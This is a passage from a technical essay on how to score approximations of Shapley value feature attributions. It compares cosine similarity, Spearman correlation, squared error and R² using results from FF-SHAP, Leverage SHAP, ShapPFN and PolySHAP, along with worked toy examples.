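Jethani and colleagues enforce efficiency by adding the same amount to every entry so that the sum is correct. An output of (4, 4, 0.4) sums to 8.4 instead of 9, so each entry gains 0.2. They proved that this correction brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values.

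On three tabular datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to get as close to the converged KernelSHAP values as the explainer did in a single pass.

In *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, Alkhatib and Boström changed this design in three ways to make FF-SHAP. They train the explainer directly on reference values, which they get by running KernelSHAP to convergence on the training examples. They also give the explainer the black-box model's prediction as an extra input. Finally, they use a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the explainer's output and the reference values. FastSHAP could not have used this loss because it has no reference values.

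They tested FF-SHAP on ten tabular datasets with 5 to 38 features and between about 4,200 and 98,000 rows. The models they explained were XGBoost classifiers, which are ensembles of decision trees. FastSHAP and FF-SHAP had the same architecture and hyperparameters, and they used a development set to decide when to stop training. The scores below are Spearman correlations with converged KernelSHAP values on the test sets.

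| Dataset | Features | FastSHAP | FF-SHAP, squared-error loss | FF-SHAP, cosine loss | FF-SHAP, cosine loss, 15% of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.810 | 0.857 | **0.861** | 0.803 |
| Bank32nh | 32 | 0.598 | 0.652 | **0.692** | 0.600 |
| Churn | 20 | 0.311 | 0.404 | **0.534** | 0.462 |
| Delta Ailerons | 5 | 0.867 | 0.905 | **0.906** | 0.848 |
| Electricity | 8 | 0.625 | **0.725** | 0.702 | 0.655 |
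| Elevators | 18 | 0.828 | 0.853 | **0.855** | 0.829 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.678 | 0.720 | **0.721** | 0.580 |
| JM1 | 21 | 0.781 | 0.837 | **0.849** | 0.787 |
| MC1 | 38 | 0.198 | 0.208 | **0.723** | 0.692 |
| PC2 | 36 | 0.299 | 0.430 | **0.588** | 0.565 |

With all the training data and the cosine loss, FF-SHAP beat FastSHAP on every dataset, and the average correlation rose from 0.600 to 0.743. It still won on all ten datasets with 60% of the data and on nine with 30%. With 15% it won on seven, and the overall difference was no longer significant. The amount of data matters because FF-SHAP needs converged Shapley values for every example it learns from, and even 15% of the Higgs training set is more than 13,000 predictions.

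### What the ablation tests

The two middle columns of scores come from an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest. Cosine loss gave higher scores than squared-error loss on nine of the ten datasets, a difference Alkhatib and Boström report as significant at the 0.05 level. The gains vary widely. On four datasets they are 0.004 or less, while on MC1 the correlation is 0.723 with cosine loss and 0.208 with squared error. On Electricity, squared error gave the higher score, 0.725 compared with 0.702. The average gain is 0.084, but the median is only 0.008.

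FF-SHAP also beats FastSHAP on all ten datasets when it uses the squared-error loss. On the seven datasets other than Churn, MC1 and PC2, this version accounts for about nine tenths of the total improvement over FastSHAP, so most of the improvement there comes from learning from reference values. The extra input also helps, but it adds at most 0.026 on any dataset. On Churn, MC1 and PC2, the cosine loss accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement.

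The large gains may come from how the two losses weight predictions. If one prediction has attributions ten times as large as another's, the same relative error counts a hundred times as much in the squared-error loss. The cosine loss weights every prediction equally, as does an average of Spearman correlations. If a few predictions in MC1 have much larger attributions than the rest, squared error would train the explainer mainly on those few. This could be tested simply by scaling every reference vector to length 1 and then training with squared error. If that closed the gap on MC1, the weighting would be the reason.

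The ablation varies the training loss but scores every explainer by Spearman correlation. It is therefore evidence that an explainer trained with a cosine loss can recover the order of the features, sometimes much better than one trained with squared error, but not that cosine is the better score for an estimate. The explainers trained with squared error could well have scored better on a measure of distance.

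### The toy example

Alkhatib and Boström's argument for cosine starts from the premise that different estimates of Shapley values may have different scales. They illustrate the problem with a reference of (0.15, 0.2, 0.1) and two estimates:

| Estimate | L2 distance (lower is better) | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.45, 0.2) | 0.308 | 0.998 | 1 |
| (0.01, −0.01, 0) | 0.27 | −0.131 | −0.5 |

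The first estimate is about twice the reference, with the right order and nearly the right proportions. The second is almost zero and has the wrong order, yet its L2 distance from the reference (the square root of the summed squared error) is smaller. A vector of zeros, which explains nothing, has an even smaller distance, 0.269. Any estimate that has exactly the right direction but is more than twice as long as the reference is also farther from it than a vector of zeros.

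The example's weakness is that its two estimates sum to 0.95 and 0, whereas efficiency requires them to sum to 0.45, as the reference does. That total can be computed without knowing any Shapley values. Neither KernelSHAP nor FastSHAP with its additive correction could return either estimate. After that correction, the second estimate is better even by cosine similarity.

Alkhatib and Boström also observed a change of scale in practice, when KernelSHAP's absolute values on the Scene dataset shrank as it drew more samples. The L2 distance between these values and a fixed set of FastSHAP explanations shrank too, but cosine similarity and Spearman correlation showed no such improvement. Alkhatib and Boström conclude that L2 distance can give a false impression of growing accuracy.

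Sampling noise could explain the shrinking values. Efficiency fixes the sum of the signed values, but noise can still inflate the sum of the absolute values until it averages out. The distance would then have fallen because the reference became less noisy, not because FastSHAP improved. A less noisy reference should normally also raise the cosine, unless the FastSHAP explanations had little in common with it to begin with.

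### The missing scale

A cosine loss gives an explainer no information about how large the attributions should be. The outputs (6, 2, 1), (0.06, 0.02, 0.01) and (600, 200, 100) all have the same loss.

In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) showed how training with cosine similarity changes a vector's length. The gradient is always perpendicular to the vector e, and its size is sin θ / |e|, where θ is the angle between e and the target. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step can only make the vector longer. A longer vector has a smaller gradient at the same angle, so learning slows down. The result does not apply exactly to a network, because training adjusts its weights rather than its outputs directly, but they found that lengths grew in real training too.

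In their image models, vectors were longer for inputs that resembled the training data. If explainers behave the same way, a long attribution vector could mean that the input resembles the training data rather than that its features have large effects.

The output of such an explainer therefore needs rescaling before it can be read as amounts. The obvious method is to multiply it by the required sum and divide by its own sum, which turns (0.06, 0.02, 0.01) into (6, 2, 1) when the required sum is 9. FastSHAP's additive correction would be a poor choice here because it would add 2.97 to each entry. The result, (3.03, 2.99, 2.98), splits the credit almost equally and lowers the cosine from 0.956 to 0.852.

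Multiplying the estimates so that their sum matches the reference sum can make them much less accurate when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. Suppose the reference is (5, −4, −0.5), which sums to 0.5, and the explainer returns (5, −4.4, −0.5), which sums to 0.1. The cosine is 0.999 and the scale is already about right, but matching the sums would multiply every estimate by five.

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) deals with scale by reporting Euclidean distance for the size of the disagreement and cosine distance (1 − cos) for its direction.

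Squared error remains common for training. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for eight definitions of the Shapley value with weighted squared error, and checked them by mean squared error and overlap among the top features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bases its losses on weighted least squares. Alkhatib and colleagues do the same for the network that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions. It computes each prediction by adding up its Shapley values, so an arbitrary scale for those values would make the predictions arbitrary too.

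## The case for measuring the size of the errors

A Shapley value is an amount in the units of the model's output. If a model predicts house prices in dollars, each feature's value is in dollars, and the values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation ignore the overall scale. In the three-feature game, doubling the exact values gives (10, 7, 1), which scores 1 on both measures although it sums to 18 instead of 9. Its squared error is 37.5, the same as for a vector of zeros.

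Cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation are unsuitable on their own for anyone who uses Shapley values as amounts, for instance to tell a seller how many dollars a garage adds to the estimated price of a house.

### How squared error relates to cosine

The dot product of the reference r and the estimate e equals |r| |e| cos, so expanding the squared distance between them gives

|r − e|² = |r|² + |e|² − 2 |r| |e| cos

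This can be rearranged as

|r − e|² = (|r| − |e|)² + 2 |r| |e| (1 − cos)

The first term is the error in length and the second is the error in direction. For the estimate (6, 2, 1) they are 0.08 and 3.42, which add up to the squared error of 3.5. For the doubled vector, the entire squared error of 37.5 is error in length, which cosine similarity does not measure.

Dividing the squared error between the estimated vector e and the exact vector r by |r|² removes the units. The resulting relative squared error is 1 + q² − 2q cos, where q = |e| / |r| and cos is the cosine similarity. If this error is η, with η below 1, the cosine must be at least √(1 − η). But even a cosine of 1 puts no limit on the error, because q can still take any positive value.

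Musco and Witter (2024) use relative squared error in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Their method, Leverage SHAP, changes how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. It picks a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. They compared its estimates with exact TreeSHAP values on eight datasets. The table shows their median errors on three of these datasets, with ten model evaluations per feature, and the lowest cosine possible at each error.

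| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0177 (cosine ≥ 0.991) | 0.00205 (≥ 0.999) | 0.000119 (≥ 0.9999) |
| Adult | 0.0412 (≥ 0.979) | 0.00491 (≥ 0.998) | 0.00102 (≥ 0.999) |
| Communities | 0.0876 (≥ 0.955) | 0.0161 (≥ 0.992) | 0.00916 (≥ 0.995) |

On Adult, plain KernelSHAP's error is 40 times Leverage SHAP's, but cosines of 0.979 and 0.999 would look similar in a results table. This is partly a matter of presentation, because reporting 1 − cos would make the gap visible.

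### Why estimator papers use squared error

Squared error is easy to predict for an unbiased sampler. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, call mean squared error (MSE) a widespread measure and show that its expected value is the average variance of the features' marginal contributions, divided by the number of sampling rounds. In the three-feature game, the variances over the six orders are 1 for A, 19/12 for B and 1/4 for C. They sum to 17/6, which is the expected total squared error from a single random order. Cosine has no such simple formula because it divides by the length of the estimate, which is random. The expected Spearman correlation also depends on how far apart the exact values are.

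The connection is closer for KernelSHAP, because the method is itself a least-squares regression. A lemma by Musco and Witter implies that if an estimate satisfies efficiency, its weighted misfit over all coalitions exceeds the smallest possible misfit by exactly (d − 1)/d times its squared error. In the three-feature game, the exact values have a misfit of 7/3 and the estimate (6, 2, 1) has a misfit of 14/3. The difference, 7/3, is two thirds of the estimate's squared error, 3.5. An estimator that satisfies efficiency and nearly minimises the full misfit must therefore have a small squared error.

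Musco and Witter use this to turn a guarantee about the regression into one about the values. The relative squared error stays below εγ with high probability, where ε is the tolerance the user chooses and γ measures how badly even the exact Shapley values fit the coalitions. The number of evaluations this requires grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Games with strong interactions have a larger γ, and in Musco and Witter's experiments the error of every regression-based method grew with γ.

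Other guarantees take a similar form. *Adalina* (2026) gives the number of evaluations that keeps the estimates within a chosen distance of the exact values with a chosen probability. Halving that distance quadruples the number of evaluations. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also analyses the mean squared error of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP.

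Mitchell and colleagues bound the error for each feature by the product of two numbers. The first measures how unevenly the sampled orders cover all possible orders, and the second measures how strongly the feature's marginal contribution varies with the order. Only the second depends on the model, so a researcher can compare sets of orders before running any model.

Mitchell and colleagues computed MSE against exact values for tree models, pooling ten predictions per dataset. Sampling each order together with its reverse had the lowest error of the existing methods on all six datasets. They had no exact values for their neural networks, so they ran each sampler 25 times and estimated the MSE from the spread of the results. This works because the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate is its variance, but the spread would understate the error of a biased estimator.

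Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) reported both an error size and a rank correlation in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. For each feature and coalition size, their method, DASP, treats the other members of the coalition as random. It passes the mean and variance of the resulting signals through the network's layers and compares the expected output with and without the feature. It then averages the differences over coalition sizes to estimate the feature's Shapley value.

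They measured the size of the errors with root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of MSE) and agreement on the order with Spearman. RMSE is in the same units as the output. In their first test, the network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease on a scale from 0 to 176, so an RMSE of 1 would mean a typical error of one point on that scale. The network had 18 features, and they computed exact values for 100 test cases, using 262,144 evaluations for each. For DNA sequences of 200 letters and images of 784 pixels, they used a converged sampler as the reference.

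DASP was more accurate than the other fast approximations, and samplers needed many more evaluations to match it. But DASP is biased, so some error remains however long it runs, and on the Parkinson's data the samplers eventually became more accurate.

More recent work still uses squared error. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) measures approximation quality by the MSE between estimated and exhaustively computed values. The benchmark in *shapiq* (2024) reports MSE, mean absolute error and the precision of the top five features.

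### ShapPFN and negative R²

Sena and Azevedo (2026) report all three kinds of score in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is trained on many synthetic tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Their model, ShapPFN, builds each prediction by adding one contribution per feature to a base value, much like the network of Alkhatib and colleagues. Its training includes a Shapley loss similar to FastSHAP's.

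The evaluation compared the contributions with KernelSHAP values on 50 test instances from each of 14 datasets. It also included a version with the same architecture but no Shapley loss. That version's contributions still add up to the prediction minus the base value, but its training does not constrain the base value to equal the model's baseline output.

| Dataset | R², full | Cosine, full | Spearman, full | R², no Shapley loss | Cosine, no Shapley loss | Spearman, no Shapley loss |
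|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| analcat-dmft | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.982 | −0.462 | 0.632 | 0.833 |
| blood-transf | 0.939 | 0.988 | 0.970 | −0.826 | 0.698 | 0.607 |
| wilt | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.965 | −0.024 | 0.534 | 0.447 |
| tic-tac-toe | 0.958 | 0.983 | 0.848 | 0.270 | 0.588 | 0.271 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.954 | 0.179 | 0.750 | 0.687 |

R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variation of the reference values around their mean. In the three-feature game the mean is 3 and the variation is 4 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 10.5, so the estimate (6, 2, 1) has an R² of 1 − 3.5/10.5 = 0.67. The estimate (3, 3, 3), which only requires dividing the total equally, has an R² of zero. A negative R² for a single prediction therefore means that an equal split is closer to the reference than the estimate is.

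An estimate can have a negative R² and still do well on the other two scores. Doubling the exact values gives an R² of −2.57 but a cosine similarity and Spearman correlation of 1. This can happen even when an estimate satisfies efficiency. The earlier example (9, 1, −1) has the right order and a cosine similarity of 0.860, but its R² is −1.33 because it exaggerates the differences between the features.

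Something similar may have happened on analcat-dmft. For one prediction whose reference values average zero, R² equals 2q cos − q², where q is again the ratio of the estimate's length to the reference's. With a cosine of 0.632, R² can reach at most 0.40. It turns negative when the estimate is more than 1.26 times as long as the reference and reaches −0.462 at 1.56 times, so contributions a little over 50% too large would be enough to produce that value.

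The low R² could come from estimates of the wrong length, but also from reference values that are mostly of one sign. Such values vary less around their mean, so the same squared error lowers R² further. An estimate with the same length as the reference and a cosine of 0.632 would have an R² of about −0.47 if the mean accounted for half of the reference's squared length. The published scores summarise 50 predictions, so either or both causes could have contributed.

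The Spearman correlation of 0.833 is less impressive than it looks. The dataset has only four features, and swapping two adjacent features in an otherwise correct ranking gives a correlation of 0.8.

Without the Shapley loss, the model has a higher cosine similarity on blood-transf than on wilt (0.698 against 0.534) but a much lower R² (−0.826 against −0.024). Its explanations on blood-transf match the proportions of the reference values better, but the amounts are further off relative to how much the reference values vary.

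On tic-tac-toe, the full model estimates the Shapley values nearly correctly, with an R² of 0.958 and a cosine similarity of 0.983, but its Spearman correlation of 0.848 is the lowest of the 14. With nine features, one for each square of the board, moving one square four places from its correct rank and shifting the squares in between would give a correlation of 0.833. Small errors can change the ranking this much if several squares have similar Shapley values.

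### When only the leading features matter

Some users need neither the amounts nor the full order. A doctor may want to know only which three measurements contributed most to a prediction. Top-k precision is the share of the k features with the largest reference values that are also in the estimate's top k. In the three-feature game, the estimate (4, 5, 0) has a top-1 precision of 0, because it ranks B first instead of A, and a top-2 precision of 1.

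If two features tie in the reference for the last place in the top k, either is a correct answer, so Kolpaczki and colleagues count the overlap with whichever correct set matches best. They also use the inclusion–exclusion error, which measures how far the selection is from a correct one in units of output. Choosing B instead of A gives an error of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. If A and B had been worth 5 and 4.99, the error would have been only 0.01, but the precision would still have been 0.

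A low squared error does not guarantee a good top k. Kolpaczki and colleagues found that the methods that estimate all the values best are not necessarily the ones that best identify the leading features. Squared error depends on the variance of each estimate separately, whereas deciding whether A is above B depends on the variance of the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the errors in A and B tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel when the two are compared. CMCS, the method Kolpaczki and colleagues propose, is designed to use this. It draws one random coalition and measures, for every feature, the difference in the coalition's value with and without that feature. Permutation sampling tends to produce errors in opposite directions, because the contributions along an order have a fixed sum, so overestimating one feature means underestimating others.

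Applying both methods to the three-feature game shows how much this matters:

| One round of sampling | Permutation sampling | CMCS |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Covariance of A and B | −1.17 | 0.5 |
| Variance of A − B | 4.92 | 1.58 |
| Probability of ranking B above A | 1/3 | 1/12 |

The two methods have the same expected squared error, but permutation sampling is four times as likely to get the order of A and B wrong. However, CMCS estimates don't always satisfy efficiency. For example, if CMCS draws the empty coalition, it returns (4, 2, 0), which sums to 6.

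### Objections to squared error

The most obvious problem with squared error is that it depends on the units of the model's output. Predicting life expectancy in days instead of years multiplies every squared error by about 133,000, although the explanations are equally good. Absolute error also depends on the units. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) reports median absolute differences between a new exact method and an existing one. They are about 0.00000001 on the Adult dataset, where the output is a probability, and 0.0000023 on a dataset where the output is life expectancy in years. Because the units differ, these numbers do not show that the method did worse on the second dataset.

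Units can also make an error easier to judge than a cosine similarity, which has none. On the life expectancy data, an existing sampler that used 2,744 of the 65,536 coalitions had a median absolute error of 0.038 years, or about two weeks of life.

Averaging squared errors can also mislead. Predictions with large attributions dominate a benchmark's average squared error, as they do a squared-error training loss. Averaging over features lowers the error when many features are null, even if the estimates for the other features are no better. Adding 97 null features with correct estimates of zero to the three-feature game would lower the MSE of (6, 2, 1) from 1.17 to 0.035.

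The same absolute error can also matter more as a game grows, because the Shapley values can shrink. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies the value of one dataset among many. With I datasets, that value shrinks roughly like log(I)/I, so an estimator's absolute error can tend to zero and still be large compared with the value.

Relative squared error and R² do not depend on the units of the values. Null features correctly estimated as zero leave relative squared error unchanged, but they can raise R² because they change the mean of the reference values. Adding the 97 null features to the three-feature game would raise the R² of (6, 2, 1) from 0.67 to 0.90. Relative squared error divides by the squared length of the reference vector, and R² divides by the variation in its values, so a small error can produce a very poor score when the reference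 values are all close to zero or, for R², close to each other.

Squared error also favours estimates that are too short. For a given direction, the squared error in the identity above is smallest when |e| = |r| cos, so unless the direction is perfect, the best length is shorter than the true one. This is how a nearly empty explanation could score better than one with the right proportions in Alkhatib and Boström's toy example.

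The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. Noise makes the vector of unbiased estimates too long on average, so shrinking it can reduce the squared error. Multiplying every single-order estimate in the three-feature game by 0.93 lowers the expected squared error from 2.83 to 2.63, but the values then sum to 8.37 instead of 9. Reducing each estimate's distance from the equal split of 3 to 79% of its original size keeps the sum at 9 and lowers the expected squared error more, to 2.23.

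Statisticians know this effect as Stein's paradox. The James–Stein estimator shrinks an observation towards a common target. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains that this estimator always has a lower expected squared error than the observation itself when three or more means are estimated from one observation with normally distributed noise. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) says the error falls because the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias, and suggests the mean of the entries as a natural target.

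For a single prediction, the shrunken estimate is closer on average, so a user who wants to minimize total squared error should prefer it. The bias matters more when someone combines many estimates. With the 79% rule, C receives 1.03 on average instead of 0.5, and A receives 4.58 instead of 5. Averaging the unshrunken estimates from many orders would bring both close to their exact values, but averaging the shrunken ones would not remove this bias.

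## Whether the order of small attributions should count

An estimate can have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the exact Shapley values and still have a negative Spearman correlation. This can happen when one feature has a large value and the others have small values that lie close together. Noise that is tiny compared with the large value can then reorder the small ones.

### A model of the noise

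Suppose that each entry of the estimate e is the reference value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise is as likely to raise the dot product of r and e as to lower it, so the dot product stays close to |r|². The squared length of e grows to about |r|² + dσ², because the noise adds σ² on average for each of the d features. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

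cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + dσ² / |r|²)

Since dσ² is the expected total squared error, the formula also works when unbiased errors are not independent. In the three-feature game, an estimate from a single random order has an expected squared error of 17/6, and |r|² is 37.5, so the formula gives a cosine of 0.964. The average cosine over the six orders is 0.965.

Whether the estimate puts two features in the right order depends on the gap between them. The difference between their estimated values has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the probability that they swap is

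P(swap) = Φ(−|rᵢ − rⱼ| / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Two features that are 2σ apart swap about 8% of the time, and two with almost equal values swap nearly half the time.

These probabilities determine the expected Spearman correlation. If there are no ties, the short formula for Spearman can be rewritten as

ρ = 1 − 12 Σ (places apart) / [ d (d² − 1) ]

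The sum covers the pairs that the estimate puts in the wrong order, and "places apart" is the distance between the two features in the reference ranking. The expected value of ρ uses a sum over all pairs instead, with each distance multiplied by the probability that the estimate swaps the pair.

The table applies both formulas to two references with ten features each. In the uneven reference, one feature has the value 10 and the other nine have values from 0.01 to 0.09. In the even reference, the values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

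| Reference | σ | Cosine | Chance that closest neighbours swap | Expected Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.005 | 0.999999 | 8% | 0.99 |
| Uneven | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 44% | 0.61 |
| Uneven | 0.5 | 0.988 | 49% | 0.31 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.997 | 8% | 0.99 |

With σ = 0.5, the cosines for the two references are almost the same, but the expected Spearman correlation is 0.31 for one and 0.99 for the other. This is because cosine depends on the size of the noise relative to the whole vector, while Spearman depends on its size relative to the gaps between the features' Shapley values.

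The opposite disagreement, a low cosine with a nearly perfect Spearman correlation, is unlikely under this model. If σ equals the root-mean-square reference value, the cosine is about 0.71, and the estimate puts at least about one pair of values in six in the wrong order on average. A systematic error can produce this disagreement, because it can distort the values without changing their order.

### Near-ties and null features

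The worst case for the uneven reference is an estimate that gives the top feature its exact value of 10 and reverses the other nine. Its cosine similarity is 0.9999 and its Spearman correlation is −0.45. The reversal doesn't change the sum, so an estimator that satisfies efficiency could return this vector. The total squared error is 0.024, compared with a squared length of about 100 for the reference.

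Random noise rarely reverses a whole list. If an estimate ranks everything correctly except for a block of k neighbouring features, which it puts in random order, its expected Spearman correlation is

1 − (k³ − k) / (d³ − d)

If an estimate puts the small attributions in random order but ranks the other features correctly, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.27 when nine of ten features have small attributions. It is 0.23 when 55 of 60 do, even though the five leading features are in exactly the right order. The value is the same whether the small attributions are at the bottom of the list, as when ranking by absolute value, or in the middle, as can happen when some attributions are negative.

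Null features cause a related problem. Suppose the reference is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the estimate matches the first value but gives the three null features small, distinct values such as 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. With ties averaged, the reference ranks are 4, 2, 2, 2 and the estimated ranks are 4, 1, 2, 3. The Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between these ranks, is 3/√15, or about 0.775, and no other order of the three small values gives a higher one. The cosine similarity is above 0.99999.

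In general, if k of the d features are null and the estimate has no ties, Spearman cannot exceed

√(1 − (k³ − k) / (d³ − d))

If 90 of 100 features have exact Shapley values of zero and the estimate gives them all different values, the Spearman correlation can be at most 0.52, however small the errors are. An estimate that returned exactly zero for all 90 could score 1.

Permutation sampling gives a null feature exactly zero, because all of the feature's marginal contributions are zero. KernelSHAP can give a null feature nonzero credit when it fits only a sample of coalitions. Suppose a game with features A, B and C assigns 2 to every coalition that contains both A and B, and 0 to the rest. C is a null feature, and the exact Shapley values are (1, 1, 0). KernelSHAP fit to only the coalitions {A} and {B} gives A and B zero, so C receives 2 to satisfy the efficiency constraint.

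The noise model gives every feature the same σ, which is incorrect for permutation sampling here. Permutation sampling therefore has an advantage over KernelSHAP in Spearman correlation on data with many null features. This could be much larger than any advantage it has in squared error.

### PolySHAP on games with many features

The PolySHAP experiments may show this effect in practice. PolySHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues proposed, extends KernelSHAP's regression by fitting numbers to groups of features, such as pairs and triples, as well as to single features. A group's number counts only when all its members are present. PolySHAP then divides each group's number equally among its members.

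For the three-feature game, the fit assigns 4, 2 and 0 to the features A, B and C, and 2, 1 and 0 to the pairs AB, BC and AC. Each feature also gets half the value of each pair it belongs to, so A gets 4 + 1 = 5, B gets 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and C gets 0.5. These are the exact Shapley values.

The extra numbers require more data, because the regression needs at least one evaluation for each number it fits. With 60 features there are 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Fumagalli and colleagues allowed at most 20,000 evaluations, so in their largest games they could include only a small share of the triples.

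The experiments tested the method on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, using 30 randomly selected predictions for each game. Four games had at least 60 features: the synthetic CG60 and IL60, with 60 each, NHANES, with 79, and Crime, with 101. The baselines included permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, and RegressionMSR, which fits a tree model to the sampled coalitions and then corrects the result. The experiments compared all methods' estimates with exact values using MSE, top-5 precision and Spearman correlation.

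On the four largest games, the baselines clearly beat PolySHAP on Spearman correlation. PolySHAP did well on top-5 precision, so Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture that the difference is mainly due to features with small absolute Shapley values. An estimator can have perfect top-5 precision and a Spearman correlation near 0.2, as the calculation for 55 features out of 60 shows.

The mean squared errors allow a partial check of this conjecture:

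| Game | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | PolySHAP, half the pairs | PolySHAP, all pairs | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL60 | 0.00010 | 0.00018 | 0.000073 | 0.00011 | **0.000065** |
| CG60 | 0.00010 | 0.00023 | **0.000058** | 0.000095 | 0.00024 |
| NHANES | 0.0076 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.24 | **0.00045** |
| Crime | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | **0.58** |

With half the pairs, PolySHAP has a lower squared error than permutation sampling and KernelSHAP on all four games. If it ranks the features less accurately than either method, the small attributions are a plausible cause, because they barely affect squared error.

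On NHANES, the version with all pairs has a squared error 20 times KernelSHAP's and more than 500 times RegressionMSR's, which is too large to be explained by a few swaps among unimportant features. The error is probably this large because the regression fits 3,160 numbers to only 3,174 evaluations, which makes it very unstable. Poor Spearman correlations for this version could therefore come from large errors throughout the vector.

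The plots of top-5 precision and Spearman correlation start at 0.70, so they don't show how far below 0.70 a method falls. Fumagalli and colleagues also note that the largest games need more evaluations than the small tabular ones to reach a similar top-5 precision. The Spearman result depends on how coalitions were sampled. The baselines did best when coalitions were drawn singly, but Fumagalli and colleagues describe PolySHAP and RegressionMSR as the best methods on Spearman too when each coalition was paired with its complement.

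The conjecture is plausible but untested. Since the exact Shapley values are available, one could test it directly by leaving out the features with small values and computing Spearman correlation on the rest. If PolySHAP then matched the baselines, the small attributions would explain its lower correlation on the full set of features.

Shapley values depend only on the differences between the value of each coalition and that of its complement. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) proposes OddSHAP, which fits only the terms that affect those differences and appear important. It takes much less computation than PolySHAP with higher-order terms and, with enough evaluations, is more accurate than RegressionMSR.

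### When small attributions matter

An auditor may want to know whether a credit model uses an applicant's sex at all. If the exact value for sex is 0.02 and several other features are null, an estimate that gives 0.02 to one of the null features and zero to sex gets the answer wrong. If the largest attribution is 5, the cosine similarity stays above 0.9999. Spearman falls, so its sensitivity to small values is useful here.

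But the auditor wants to know whether a value is zero, and Spearman only compares order. Spearman would also fall if the estimate swapped two small features that the model does use, which the auditor may not care about. Even a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. In a game with v(A) = 2, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 1, B adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes after A, so its Shapley value is zero. To find out whether a feature is null, the auditor would have to look at its marginal contributions.

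The order of small attributions matters more to someone who wants to remove the least useful features from a model. Even then, mixing up features with attributions of 0.01 and 0.02 usually matters much less than mixing up features with attributions of 0.01 and 2, because the first mistake removes a feature that contributes very little.

Small attributions can also add up. Suppose one feature has a value of 10 and 99 others have values of about 0.1, so that the small values make up about half the total. An estimate that assigns the whole 19.9 to the first feature and zero to the others satisfies efficiency and has a cosine similarity of 0.995, although it nearly doubles the largest attribution. Spearman correlation does not reliably reveal the problem, because it is 0.17 if the 99 values differ slightly and 1 if they are all equal. Squared error does reveal it, because the error vector is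 almost as long as the reference vector.

When the exact values are known, even a gap of 0.01 between two attributions is real, and estimating their order correctly is difficult. Whether an agreement measure should reward this depends on how the attributions will be used. If a user reads only the top five of 60 features, the order of the other 55 should not determine which estimator is judged better.

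### Giving more weight to the top

One remedy is a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) addresses the same problem in rankings of web documents. Kendall correlation, like Spearman, treats all positions alike, so it can be low even when two rankings have nearly identical top entries. The paper proposes a weighted version of Kendall that also handles ties, because many documents have the same number of incoming links and therefore the same score.

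Weighting helps only partly in the uneven example. With the nine small features reversed, ordinary Kendall correlation is −0.6, because 36 of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. Weighting each pair by 1/i + 1/j, where i and j are the two features' positions in the reference, counted from the top, raises the correlation to −0.17. This still makes an almost perfect estimate look worse than a random one, because the weights depend on position and don't reflect that the largest attribution is 10 and the second largest is 0.09.

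*Detect influential points of feature rankings* (2023) objects to fixed weights for a related reason, arguing that a stable list and an unstable one should not get the same weights. It proposes weights that adapt to the data and decrease down the list, because it considers the top features both more relevant and more stable. Under the noise model, the top features are more stable only if the gaps between their values are wider. Two leading features with values of 10 and 9.99 are as hard to order as two small ones with values of 0.02 and 0.01.

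*Weighting by Tying* (2023) treats less important positions as partly tied, so that swapping them counts less. It distinguishes these artificial ties from real ones already in the ranking. The same distinction applies to Shapley values, since null features are really tied, while features worth 0.01 and 0.02 are tied only if someone decides the difference doesn't matter.

### A threshold for ties

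A more direct remedy is to choose the smallest difference that matters, t, and ignore smaller differences. The simplest way is to set every attribution with an absolute value below t to zero in both vectors. With t = 0.1, the nine small features in the uneven example become exact ties, and the Spearman correlation rises from −0.45 to 1. Setting t = 0.01 does the same for the estimate of (1, 0, 0, 0).

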